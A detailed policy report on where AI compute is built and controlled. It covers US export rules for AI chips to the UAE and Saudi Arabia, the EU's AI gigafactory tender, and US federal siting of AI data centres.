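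The allowance was large in absolute terms but small compared with the plans. If the 35,000 are individual chips, they would fill about 490 racks. A whole site of that size would need very roughly 90 MW, less than half the power of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. At 8-bit precision a GB300 does about as much work as two and a half H100s, so the full allowance comes to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the example training run in five or six months. A licence of this size therefore did not rule out frontier training, but neither company could expand much further without another decision from Washington.

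The gap was especially wide for Humain, which said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times as many as the licence allowed. It named xAI as the first customer for a data centre of around 500 MW. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, committed chips that could need up to 1 GW of power by 2030, and Qualcomm agreed to supply chips needing another 200 MW. Amazon's cloud business planned to provide and manage up to 150,000 accelerators in a dedicated zone in Riyadh. Humain also led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, an American model developer, in connection with a planned 2 GW cluster called Project Halo.

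Much less of this is running. At the end of August 2026, Humain, AMD and Cisco announced that a system using AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

| | Announced | Licensed | Built or delivered | Switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE (May 2025) | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025); no licence needed by listed recipients (from July 2026) | Two buildings for 200 MW (December 2026) | In commissioning (December 2026) |
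| Humain, Saudi Arabia | About 600,000 Nvidia chips, and sites with xAI, AMD, Amazon and others | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalents (November 2025) | AMD MI355X systems | AMD systems (August 2026) |

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring chip licences for certain buyers in the UAE. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) says that the rule widens access to exceptions but does not remove the licensing requirements themselves. Many reports nevertheless described the change as a general loosening. Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026), for example, said that the country had become the first Arab nation with America's trusted "A:5" export status and that the change gave it access to advanced technologies.

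US export law sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, which can use the most generous licence exceptions. The D groups contain countries that raise concerns, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missiles (D:4). BIS enforces its licence requirement for AI chips on destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they are also in A:5 or A:6. Chip exports to the UAE used to need licences because the country was in D:4.

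The new rule moves the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5. That change alone would have ended the chip licence requirement for the whole country, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* specifically keeps it. An exporter can ship AI chips there without a licence only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a new list of approved names, Supplement No. 8.

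The supplement covers two separate privileges. One is to receive advanced AI chips and servers without a licence. The other is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets approved recipients obtain many military, space and industrial goods without individual licences if they keep certain records and meet other conditions.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Limits |
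|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval runs to 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | No | Not on the list, but BIS intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving it |
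| Everyone else | No | No | Can apply for a licence or to join the list |

The list leaves the United States with considerable control. Approval of the Emirati government doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors that run machines for a ministry. Because every end user must be approved, a listed company can't simply buy chips and hand them to an unlisted partner. Approval also doesn't override the separate controls on weapons, military intelligence and Chinese-headquartered recipients. BIS made the change without prior public comment, as export control law allows, and could presumably reverse it just as quickly.

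The exemptions, however, cover most of the major buyers, including G42, OpenAI, Oracle and the largest American cloud companies. The supplement sets no maximum number of chips for any of them, so the 35,000 limit no longer constrains G42. The popular account of the rule is therefore roughly accurate for the Abu Dhabi campus, but much less so for an Emirati start-up or a state oil company that wants its own AI cluster.

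Unlisted companies can ask to join. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences, so the process gives a few political appointees wide discretion.

BIS expects the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. But a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, so that number is a poor measure of the rule's importance.

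The terms above are those of July, and the legal basis for some of them has since changed. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on wording from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation by name for a second category of chips. In November BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restored the older requirements for countries in the three D groups.

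### Making G42 American

The most unusual part of the rule is its treatment of G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which may receive chips without a licence for only 270 days. According to the introduction to the rule, if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. Under a stricter note in the supplement, the authorisation will expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American. Covington reads the two passages together to mean that the approval lapses unless the companies become American in time, but G42 would still be wise to get written confirmation.

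The rule also doesn't define a "U.S. company", which could mean one headquartered in the United States, incorporated there or mostly owned by Americans. Sheikh Tahnoun could probably keep control of G42 if it only had to move its legal seat, but would find that harder if Americans had to own most of it.

G42 seems to have started with the less drastic option of selling some shares to American investors, which it was considering in mid-July, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September it was in preliminary talks about bringing in an American company as majority shareholder and was considering setting up a new entity in the United States. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) reports that G42 had made no final decision. G42 already has an American investor, the private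 equity firm Silver Lake.

The United States might gain more from G42 becoming an American company than from the matching investments. It has little control over chips already installed, but it could regulate an American company for as long as that company ran the site. The UAE would get a steadier supply of chips but give up some control over its national champion.

The deadline also gives G42 a reason to hurry. Until April it can order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, and it will keep them whatever happens to its status afterwards. But it needs buildings and power to use them, and with 200 MW in commissioning, it will probably run out of room in its Abu Dhabi buildings before US law limits its orders.

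### Was it a good bargain for the United States?

An obvious drawback for Washington is that it has given up its most convenient way of getting information about new chip purchases. When a company applies for a licence, it has to tell the government what it is buying and for whom, and BIS can attach conditions. The chip approvals in Supplement No. 8 contain no such security or reporting conditions. The two governments may have agreed some in private, and the conditions on chips that G42 bought under its 2025 licence presumably still apply. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but an officer can't easily tell from outside what thousands of chips are computing.

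*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics also fear the UAE will rent the capacity to Beijing. The July rule left some room for this. Chinese companies still needed a licence to receive chips in the UAE, but the controls on training models for Chinese customers applied only where the exporter had reason to know of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, so they did not cover ordinary commercial rental. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The critics' worry was therefore reasonable in July but is less pressing now, provided BIS can enforce the new rule.

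Core42, one of the two Emirati companies that benefit from the UAE's higher export status, rejects the criticism. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, set out to correct "inaccurate" commentary, and the company says the higher status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The Trump family's business interests raise a different kind of doubt. MGX, the investment firm that BIS promised to treat favourably, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. MGX paid in USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. On $2 billion, that could easily be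 tens of millions of dollars a year while the tokens remain in circulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the export rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its security risks.

None of this proves that the payment affected the decision, and MGX did not get onto the list, whereas G42 did. But the rule contains only one sentence about MGX and gives no reason for singling it out, so it does little to dispel the suspicion.

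The administration's case starts with the military alliance. The United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and according to the notice, the UAE also "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the rule to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy, and to new revenue for American technology companies. On this view, the chips are part of a larger exchange that also includes drones, satellites and oil equipment, and judging it on AI alone would miss much of the benefit.

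BIS also argues in the notice that the UAE can be trusted with the technology. It calls the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and says it works closely with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks from using the country's ports. BIS gives no figures on diversion, so this argument depends on how far one trusts its judgement. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that access to chips remains limited to approved entities. The list of those entities does give the administration some support, because it indicates that the government is still concerned about diversion.

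The economic argument is the least well documented. The notice values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which looks far too high for investment already made and may include pledges. It also says that the Gulf deals will not compromise the building of data centres in the United States, but does not explain how BIS would judge that. Neither the notice nor the press release states how much the UAE has spent on American AI infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) finds that the rule removes some compulsory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which may make such spending easier.

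### Saudi Arabia's weaker terms

Saudi Arabia got no such privileges in July. Humain received the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, but the new list applies only to recipients in the UAE. An American cloud company can therefore send Nvidia chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence, but generally needs one for Riyadh. This gives the company a reason to build in the UAE first, even if Saudi Arabia offers cheaper power. Saudi Arabia would gain a lot from equal treatment, but it is unclear whether it has formally asked for it or what the United States would want in return.

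Relations with China could complicate any such request. In September 2026 Humain presented humain-m3, an Arabic-language model commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). MiniMax could have trained the model without using Humain's American chips, but the UAE agreed to give up this kind of partnership in return for access to American technology.

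## What would Europe's AI gigafactories put under European control?

An AI gigafactory is a very large AI data centre that a private-led consortium builds in the European Union, with public bodies as guaranteed customers. The EU wants up to seven of them. Each would be on European soil with a European company in charge, and would have to keep its operating data in the EU. But the chips would almost certainly be American, and American cloud companies could rent part of the site and run it largely on their own terms. Construction is still some way off, as the first deadline for bids passed only on 3 December 2026.

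The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, adopted by the Council of the EU in January 2026. Its preamble argues that Europe's best public AI machines, known as AI factories, are mainly suited to mid-range models. The next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips (Consejo de la Unión Europea, *Reglamento (UE) 2026/150 del Consejo*, 2026). The regulation gave the job of choosing the gigafactories to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the public body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July.

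### Buying time instead of buying machines

The regulation let public bodies support a gigafactory either by paying part of the cost of its computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time on it. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical analysis by the digital policy group Open Future, explains that EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time.

The consortium therefore has to raise the money and build the site itself. It has up to 18 months from signing the contract to get the first chips running. The public buyers start paying only after that, in instalments over five years. Their commitment to pay should make it easier for the consortium to borrow, but its investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns.

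EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set different terms for smaller and larger sites.

| | Smaller sites (Lot 1) | Larger sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum computing capacity, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
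| Minimum computing capacity, full scale | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power, full scale | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The only firm EU money is €1 billion for the first phase, made up of €100 million for each of four sites and €200 million for each of three. The expansion would add up to €4 billion (four sites at €400 million and three at €800 million), but that depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and is still under negotiation.

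Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, which would bring the public total to €10 billion. Officials hope private investors will add another €20 billion, making up the €30 billion that often appears in headlines. When the competition opened, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU had committed only about €1 billion of that €30 billion.

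The EU's payments also can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. With matching money from member states, public buyers would cover about a third of that spending but pay nothing separately towards the building or the running costs. A state that wants to pay more than the EU does must either accept a reduction or comply with the EU's limits on state aid.

The cap could keep the larger sites from getting their full allowance. To receive €1 billion from the EU, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment, while EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion.

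### How big is a gigafactory?

JUPITER, in Germany, is Europe's most powerful AI factory, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A full-scale gigafactory would have at least three or four times as many. That would be a big step for Europe, but the Gulf states are already working on a larger scale.

EuroHPC JU's conversion table counts each chip in a GB300 rack as 4.55 H100-equivalents. In November 2025, a single US export licence covered 35,000 GB300s for the Emirati company G42, or 159,250 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.6 times the minimum for a larger gigafactory and more than twice the minimum for a smaller one. A consortium could meet the larger minimum with about 22,000 GB300s.

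This conversion gives a high estimate of new chips' performance. At 8-bit precision, a GB300 is equivalent to only about two and a half H100s, so those 22,000 chips would match 55,000 H100s. The example training run of 10²⁷ operations would then occupy the whole site for nearly nine months. With the first-phase minimum of about 8,800 chips, it would take almost two years, and the model would probably be out of date before it was finished.

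The power requirements imply bigger sites than the chip minimum does. A 150 MW site could run nearly 60,000 GB300s, which would complete the same training run in a little over three months. At Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt, it would cost $5.7 billion, close to EuroHPC JU's estimate. The chip minimum may therefore understate what the consortia will build, especially as larger bids earn extra points up to 200,000 H100-equivalents. But a bidder can argue that it needs less power than the minimum. Even if all seven gigafactories reached the power minimum, they would total 930 MW, slightly less than the 1 GW planned for Stargate UAE alone.

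European developers would also have to share these machines. In the first contract for each site, half of the public computing time at smaller sites and 40% at larger ones is for ready-made AI services, aimed mainly at public administrations and small companies. The rest is for people who build, train or adapt models. If a public buyer needs a large undivided block of chips to train a foundation model, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". A European company that wanted to train a frontier model would probably have to negotiate a commercial contract and compete with other customers for the chips.

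### The sovereignty conditions

EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep autonomous control and oversight of the site. The strictest condition is that the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium, must be established in the EU and controlled by European companies or citizens. The test of control covers veto rights, board membership, and commercial or financial ties that confer decisive influence, as well as majority ownership. The coordinator must also have real authority over the project, so an American company couldn't qualify just by putting a small European partner's name on the bid.

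The rules for the hosting entity, which operates the site, are looser. It must be established in a member state, but its definition in the regulation does not require European ownership. The consortium may not subcontract core technical work to companies established outside the EU, but a European subsidiary of an American company is established inside it. Such a subsidiary might be able to host a gigafactory, though it would probably score badly because evaluators also consider how well a bid protects the site from foreign laws.

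The consortium must store and process operational data only in the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state. This includes telemetry, the automatic reports that machines send about their performance and faults. Telemetry can reveal how heavily customers use their chips and when, and equipment suppliers often want it. Qualified staff of the coordinator or hosting entity must carry out critical operations from within the EU, and the site must comply with the EU AI Act.

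Each gigafactory would also answer to a Public Governance Body, which would have to authorise any substantial change of ownership and approve access for customers from outside the EU where there were security concerns. It would regularly monitor the types of users at the site. That would give European governments better information about customers than most host states have, although a list of users doesn't show what they are training.

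Only some of these conditions are pass-or-fail. A bid is ineligible if its coordinator is under foreign control or its site is outside the EU, but evaluators score most of the conditions on data, operations and user screening. The criterion for European added value, which includes strategic autonomy, accounts for 6% of the final score, while the price of computing time accounts for 25%. Bidders still can't ignore sovereignty, because a bid is rejected if it gets fewer than 35 of the 60 points for European added value, and the technical criteria also cover sovereignty. But once a bid clears that minimum, its consortium may gain more by cutting its price than by making the site more independent.

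### Room for American companies

The conditions contain a large exception for anchor customers, the big clients whose long contracts make a data centre financially viable. EuroHPC JU mentions hyperscalers as an example. Anchor customers may keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and the general sovereignty and data residency conditions need not apply to those services.

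An American cloud company could therefore rent a section of a gigafactory, run its own software there and sell the computing power to its own customers. The consortium would still have to screen those customers, because that duty covers the entire site "without exception". The consortium might find this difficult, since the cloud company would know the customers and would probably supply most of the information about them.

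Chip supply is even further from European control. EuroHPC JU's conversion table lists 11 products, all from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Bidders get credit for letters of intent with "key global technology providers" and for explaining how they will comply with export controls. A letter from Nvidia may help a consortium get its chips on time, but it doesn't commit the US government to allowing their export.

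EuroHPC JU is more ambitious about software than about chips. It expects each site to run a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs within four years of opening. It only encourages bidders to consider European chips, and not until the expansion phase. That seems realistic, because a consortium that had to use European chips now would struggle to build anything competitive. But it means the US government would keep a say over every expansion and replacement of the hardware.

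### Is Europe building for its own developers?

Open Future's main objection is that the scheme could strengthen the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. A gigafactory needs customers for the capacity that public bodies don't buy, and the companies with enough demand will probably include the big American cloud providers. The analysis cites a European Commission impact assessment, which found that operators often lease new space in European data centres to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, largely because those contracts bring a faster return on investment.

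Open Future also questions whether Europe will need so much of this kind of computing. By paying for very large sites in advance, the EU encourages European AI to develop in a way that depends on them. If European companies want smaller, specialised models instead, foreign customers may end up using most of the capacity.

The official reasoning is that public demand makes the investment safe enough to attract private money. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects its role as an anchor customer to help unlock more than €20 billion. It treats the global cloud companies as useful mainly at the start, when a new site has few other clients. Each bidder must present a plan, with dates, for bringing in more European customers.

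Open Future seems right about the likely early customers. Once a consortium has filled its site with long hyperscaler contracts, it will have little commercial reason to replace them with start-ups that may not be able to pay. But EuroHPC JU has some leverage, because a consortium must meet its contractual obligations before it can get the expansion money. A larger site could get up to €800 million, so the threat of withholding it would be serious, provided the money is in the next EU budget. Excluding the hyperscalers from the start would have made the sites more European, but some sites might never have been built.

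The impact assessment that Open Future cites accompanies the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission announced plans for this law in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it becomes law, which often takes more than a year. The Act is therefore unlikely to be in force when EuroHPC JU awards the first gigafactory contracts, so the terms of the tender matter more for now.

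### Who picks the sites?

EuroHPC JU chooses between bids, but each bid already specifies its site or sites. The quality of the location and its power supply together account for only about 3% of the final score. However, EuroHPC JU expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, which may favour countries that would otherwise lose to larger neighbours.

A gigafactory bid is eligible only if the host state has sent a formal letter committing money to it. A national government can therefore stop a project on its territory before any evaluator reads the proposal. This gives a consortium good reason to choose a site where the government supports the project.

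The Spanish bid proposes a site in Móra la Nova, a Catalan town of 3,309 people. According to Tena, in *Mora la Nova i el tren de la IA*, the nearby Ascó nuclear plant is due to shut down in about four years, and local officials want the gigafactory to take over from the region's nuclear plants. Nuclear plants also have strong grid connections, which may be another reason to build nearby.

The consortium includes the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) also lists two public members, the Catalan government and SETT, a state company that invests in technology. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reports that in November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres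 of land for the project. That is about 33 acres, compared with 875 at the Stargate site in Texas.

*Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial* (Castaño, 2026) reports that the Catalan government also gave the site final planning approval, despite local opposition over its environmental impact. The Catalan government is therefore both a member of the consortium and the authority that released the land and approved the plans. The Spanish state is also a member, and the bid needs its money. The bid may be formally led by private companies, but it is hard to imagine them moving it to another region against the wishes of both governments.

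A Nordic-Baltic bid would instead divide the project between countries. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with one in Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). In mid-November the partners had not yet chosen a site in Sweden, so they apparently chose the country first.

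Under the tender, several governments can share the matching payments for a cross-border project, and evaluators may award it extra points if it benefits more countries. But at least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents at full scale, so a consortium can't qualify by adding up many small data centres.

### Late budgets and an unknown number of bids

The original deadline for all bids was 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC JU moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies tend to submit bids this large close to the deadline.

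On 5 November EuroHPC JU again extended the deadline for bids on the smaller sites, to 4 February 2027, and kept 3 December for the larger ones. It says in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. This is plausible, because a consortium can't enter an eligible bid without its host government's letter. The delay also suggests that national budgets were at least as much of an obstacle as private money.

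EuroHPC JU does not appear to have announced how many bids arrived on 3 December. The Spanish consortium was aiming for that date, which suggests it wanted one of the larger sites, but Economía Digital reported in September that the consortium was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. It is not yet clear whether it submitted a bid in time.

EuroHPC JU originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. If it keeps to that schedule for the larger sites, the first could open in the second half of 2028. The smaller ones will probably open later, since their bids aren't due until February. By the time the sites open, a consortium may well be able to meet its first-phase minimum with far fewer chips. EuroHPC JU already counts each chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks as 7.26 H100s, so about 5,500 of those chips would be enough for a larger site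 to open.

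## How does the United States influence where its own AI data centres go?

The United States has more AI compute than any other country but no national plan for where to put it. Companies choose most sites by looking for power, land and tax breaks, and then need permission from states, utilities and local governments. The federal government can speed up its own permits, help with financing and lease out its own land. In January 2025 it planned to demand security standards and model testing in return for that land, but it dropped the conditions six months later, apparently before any developer had signed a lease.

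### The American share of world compute

The best estimate of the American share is about three-quarters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts it at almost that level in May 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China and under 5% for the EU.

*AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), from the asset manager GSFM, gives a much higher US share of 93% for July 2026. That is hard to believe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. China's official total for June 2026, about 2.2 million, would be 13% of that. Even if the world total had since grown at that rate for another six months, China would have about 7%, which with a US share of 93% would leave nothing for Europe, the Gulf or Malaysia.

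The 75% figure could also include chips that American companies own abroad, because MUFG describes it as compute that the United States "controls".

Each country's share of frontier training is even harder to estimate, because developers often don't disclose where they train. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all of it, but the chart counts training by the country associated with each model, so a ByteDance model trained in Malaysia would count as Chinese. Still, most leading developers are American and the largest known sites are in the United States, so the country very probably hosts most frontier training.

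Those sites include SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Meta is building another in Richland Parish, Louisiana. None of them is on federal land.

### Permits, money and the grid

On 23 July 2025, President Trump issued his main order on the subject, which the Federal Register published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, along with many of the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them.

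Under the order, agencies look for types of project they can exempt from full environmental review. A federal permitting council can speed up projects and publish a timetable for each. The Environmental Protection Agency is to rewrite pollution rules that slow projects down, and to find contaminated industrial sites that developers could reuse.

The order also requires the Commerce Department to organise financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. If federal money covers less than half the total cost, agencies presume that it doesn't trigger an environmental review by itself.

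These measures don't steer companies to particular places, apart from favouring contaminated and federal land. They also don't change state permitting or local zoning, which are often the bigger obstacle on private land.

The federal government also has only partial control over the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, while states regulate retail supply and approve most new power plants. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the commission to set national rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW to the interstate grid.

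The White House has also asked companies to promise, under its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for new lines and plants even if they end up not using them. The pledge may affect siting more than the permitting order does, because a company that has to bring its own power will want to be near a gas pipeline.

### What the January order asked for

President Biden signed the earlier order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), in his last week in office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites for frontier AI data centres, choose developers by the end of June 2025 and have the sites at full capacity by the end of 2027. The leases were to carry many conditions, several of them about the AI models rather than the buildings.

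| Subject | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Bidders describe the frontier training they intend to do | No requirement |
| Security | Federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection of model weights | No standards; military leases are subject to "security and force protection considerations" |
| Model testing | Owners or operators sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models at the site | No requirement |
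| Investors | Disclosure of funders, and limits on any the government objects to | No requirement |
| Government use | Access to models for national security work, at market rates or better | No requirement |
| Electricity | New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | No requirement; gas and coal equipment can get faster permits |
| Costs | Developers pay for reviews, transmission, decommissioning and the market value of the land | No requirement; federal finance is possible |
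| Spare capacity | Plans to offer it to start-ups and small firms | No requirement |
| Chips | An appropriate share made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips | No requirement |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The testing clause covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, so a company that trained a model elsewhere and only ran it on federal land would have had to cooperate.

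The July order revoked all of this. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes the revoked provisions as "pages of DEI and climate requirements". That reasonably describes the clean-power clause, but not the security standards, the model evaluations or the checks on investors.

The January conditions were less firm than they look in the table, because the two departments had to impose them only where they judged that this served national security or the public interest. A developer that disliked them could also build on private land, as the owners of all the largest campuses had done. The July order doesn't stop an agency from writing security terms into an individual lease, which the Army and the nuclear weapons agency have obvious reasons to do. But the general instruction to ask for model testing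 is gone, and an agency that mainly wants a quick deal is unlikely to ask for it unprompted.

### What has happened on federal land?

By late 2026 the government had chosen developers for five large sites, but none of them appears to have a working data centre.

| Site | Developer | Plan | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy Department) | SB Energy | 10 GW | Groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026; county agreement still in draft in November |
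| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy Department) | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Selection announced in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy Department) | Amentum | Data centre with 2 GW of on-site power | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | About 1,384 acres | Conditional selection in March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2027 |
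| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres | Conditional selection in March 2026; opening planned for 2029 |

The three Energy Department sites all come from the nuclear weapons programme. Portsmouth and Paducah enriched uranium, which takes enormous amounts of electricity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists Paducah's existing transmission lines, water supply, fibre and land as its attractions. The drawback is contamination, which at Paducah will take until 2065 and about $17 billion to clean up, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

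These three sites would total almost 14 GW if developers built everything planned. That is roughly half to two-thirds of what Epoch AI expected all American AI data centres to need by late 2027, although most of the sites' capacity would arrive years later.

Portsmouth accounts for most of that total, and it is not clear how much of the campus will be on federal land. The Department of Energy (2026) says it is leasing land at the old plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank. But SB Energy's permit applications identify just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that later filings describe six data centre buildings and a large gas plant. If the first buildings go up on private land, even the January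 conditions might not have applied to them.

The site also has an unusual division of control for an American project. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and Nvidia will supply the hardware and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI will rent about 8 GW for 20 years and expects the first 800 MW in 2028. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for gas plants under a trade agreement with the United States. The US government doesn't usually tell companies where to build, but here it has helped direct foreign money to one county in Ohio.

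The Army's projects are at an earlier stage. In March, the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announced exclusive negotiations with Carlyle and CyrusOne, but no finished contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases would run for 50 years.

According to 李 in *以土地换算力*, the Army would get computing power in return for the land, and each project would cost about $2 billion. At Epoch AI's average cost, $2 billion would pay for only about 50 MW of data centre capacity with chips, or about 170 MW of buildings without them. The Fort Bliss plot is much bigger than the entire Stargate site in Abilene, so the $2 billion probably covers only a first phase.

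In November the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, with a deadline of 18 January 2027. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the Army will consider a power plant alone but will reject a data centre alone, which suggests that it wants the electricity at least as much as the computing.

Not every offer of land has led to a project. The Energy Department promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was not accepting the proposals it had asked for, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

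### States, utilities and local governments

US states can attract data centres with tax breaks or keep them out by law. North Carolina exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity, while Florida's legislature has passed a bill on where companies may build them, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). A Louisiana official cited by OPB put the construction wages from Meta's project in Richland Parish at $1.3 billion, and the taxes it would bring in at just under $1 billion over five years.

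Maine's legislature went furthest, passing a statewide moratorium that the governor vetoed. South Dakota instead let local governments regulate or ban data centres, according to the government relations firm MultiState.

Utilities decide how soon a site can get power from the grid, and state commissions typically approve the terms. This applies on federal land too. When the Energy Department announced the Paducah project, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's Public Service Commission.

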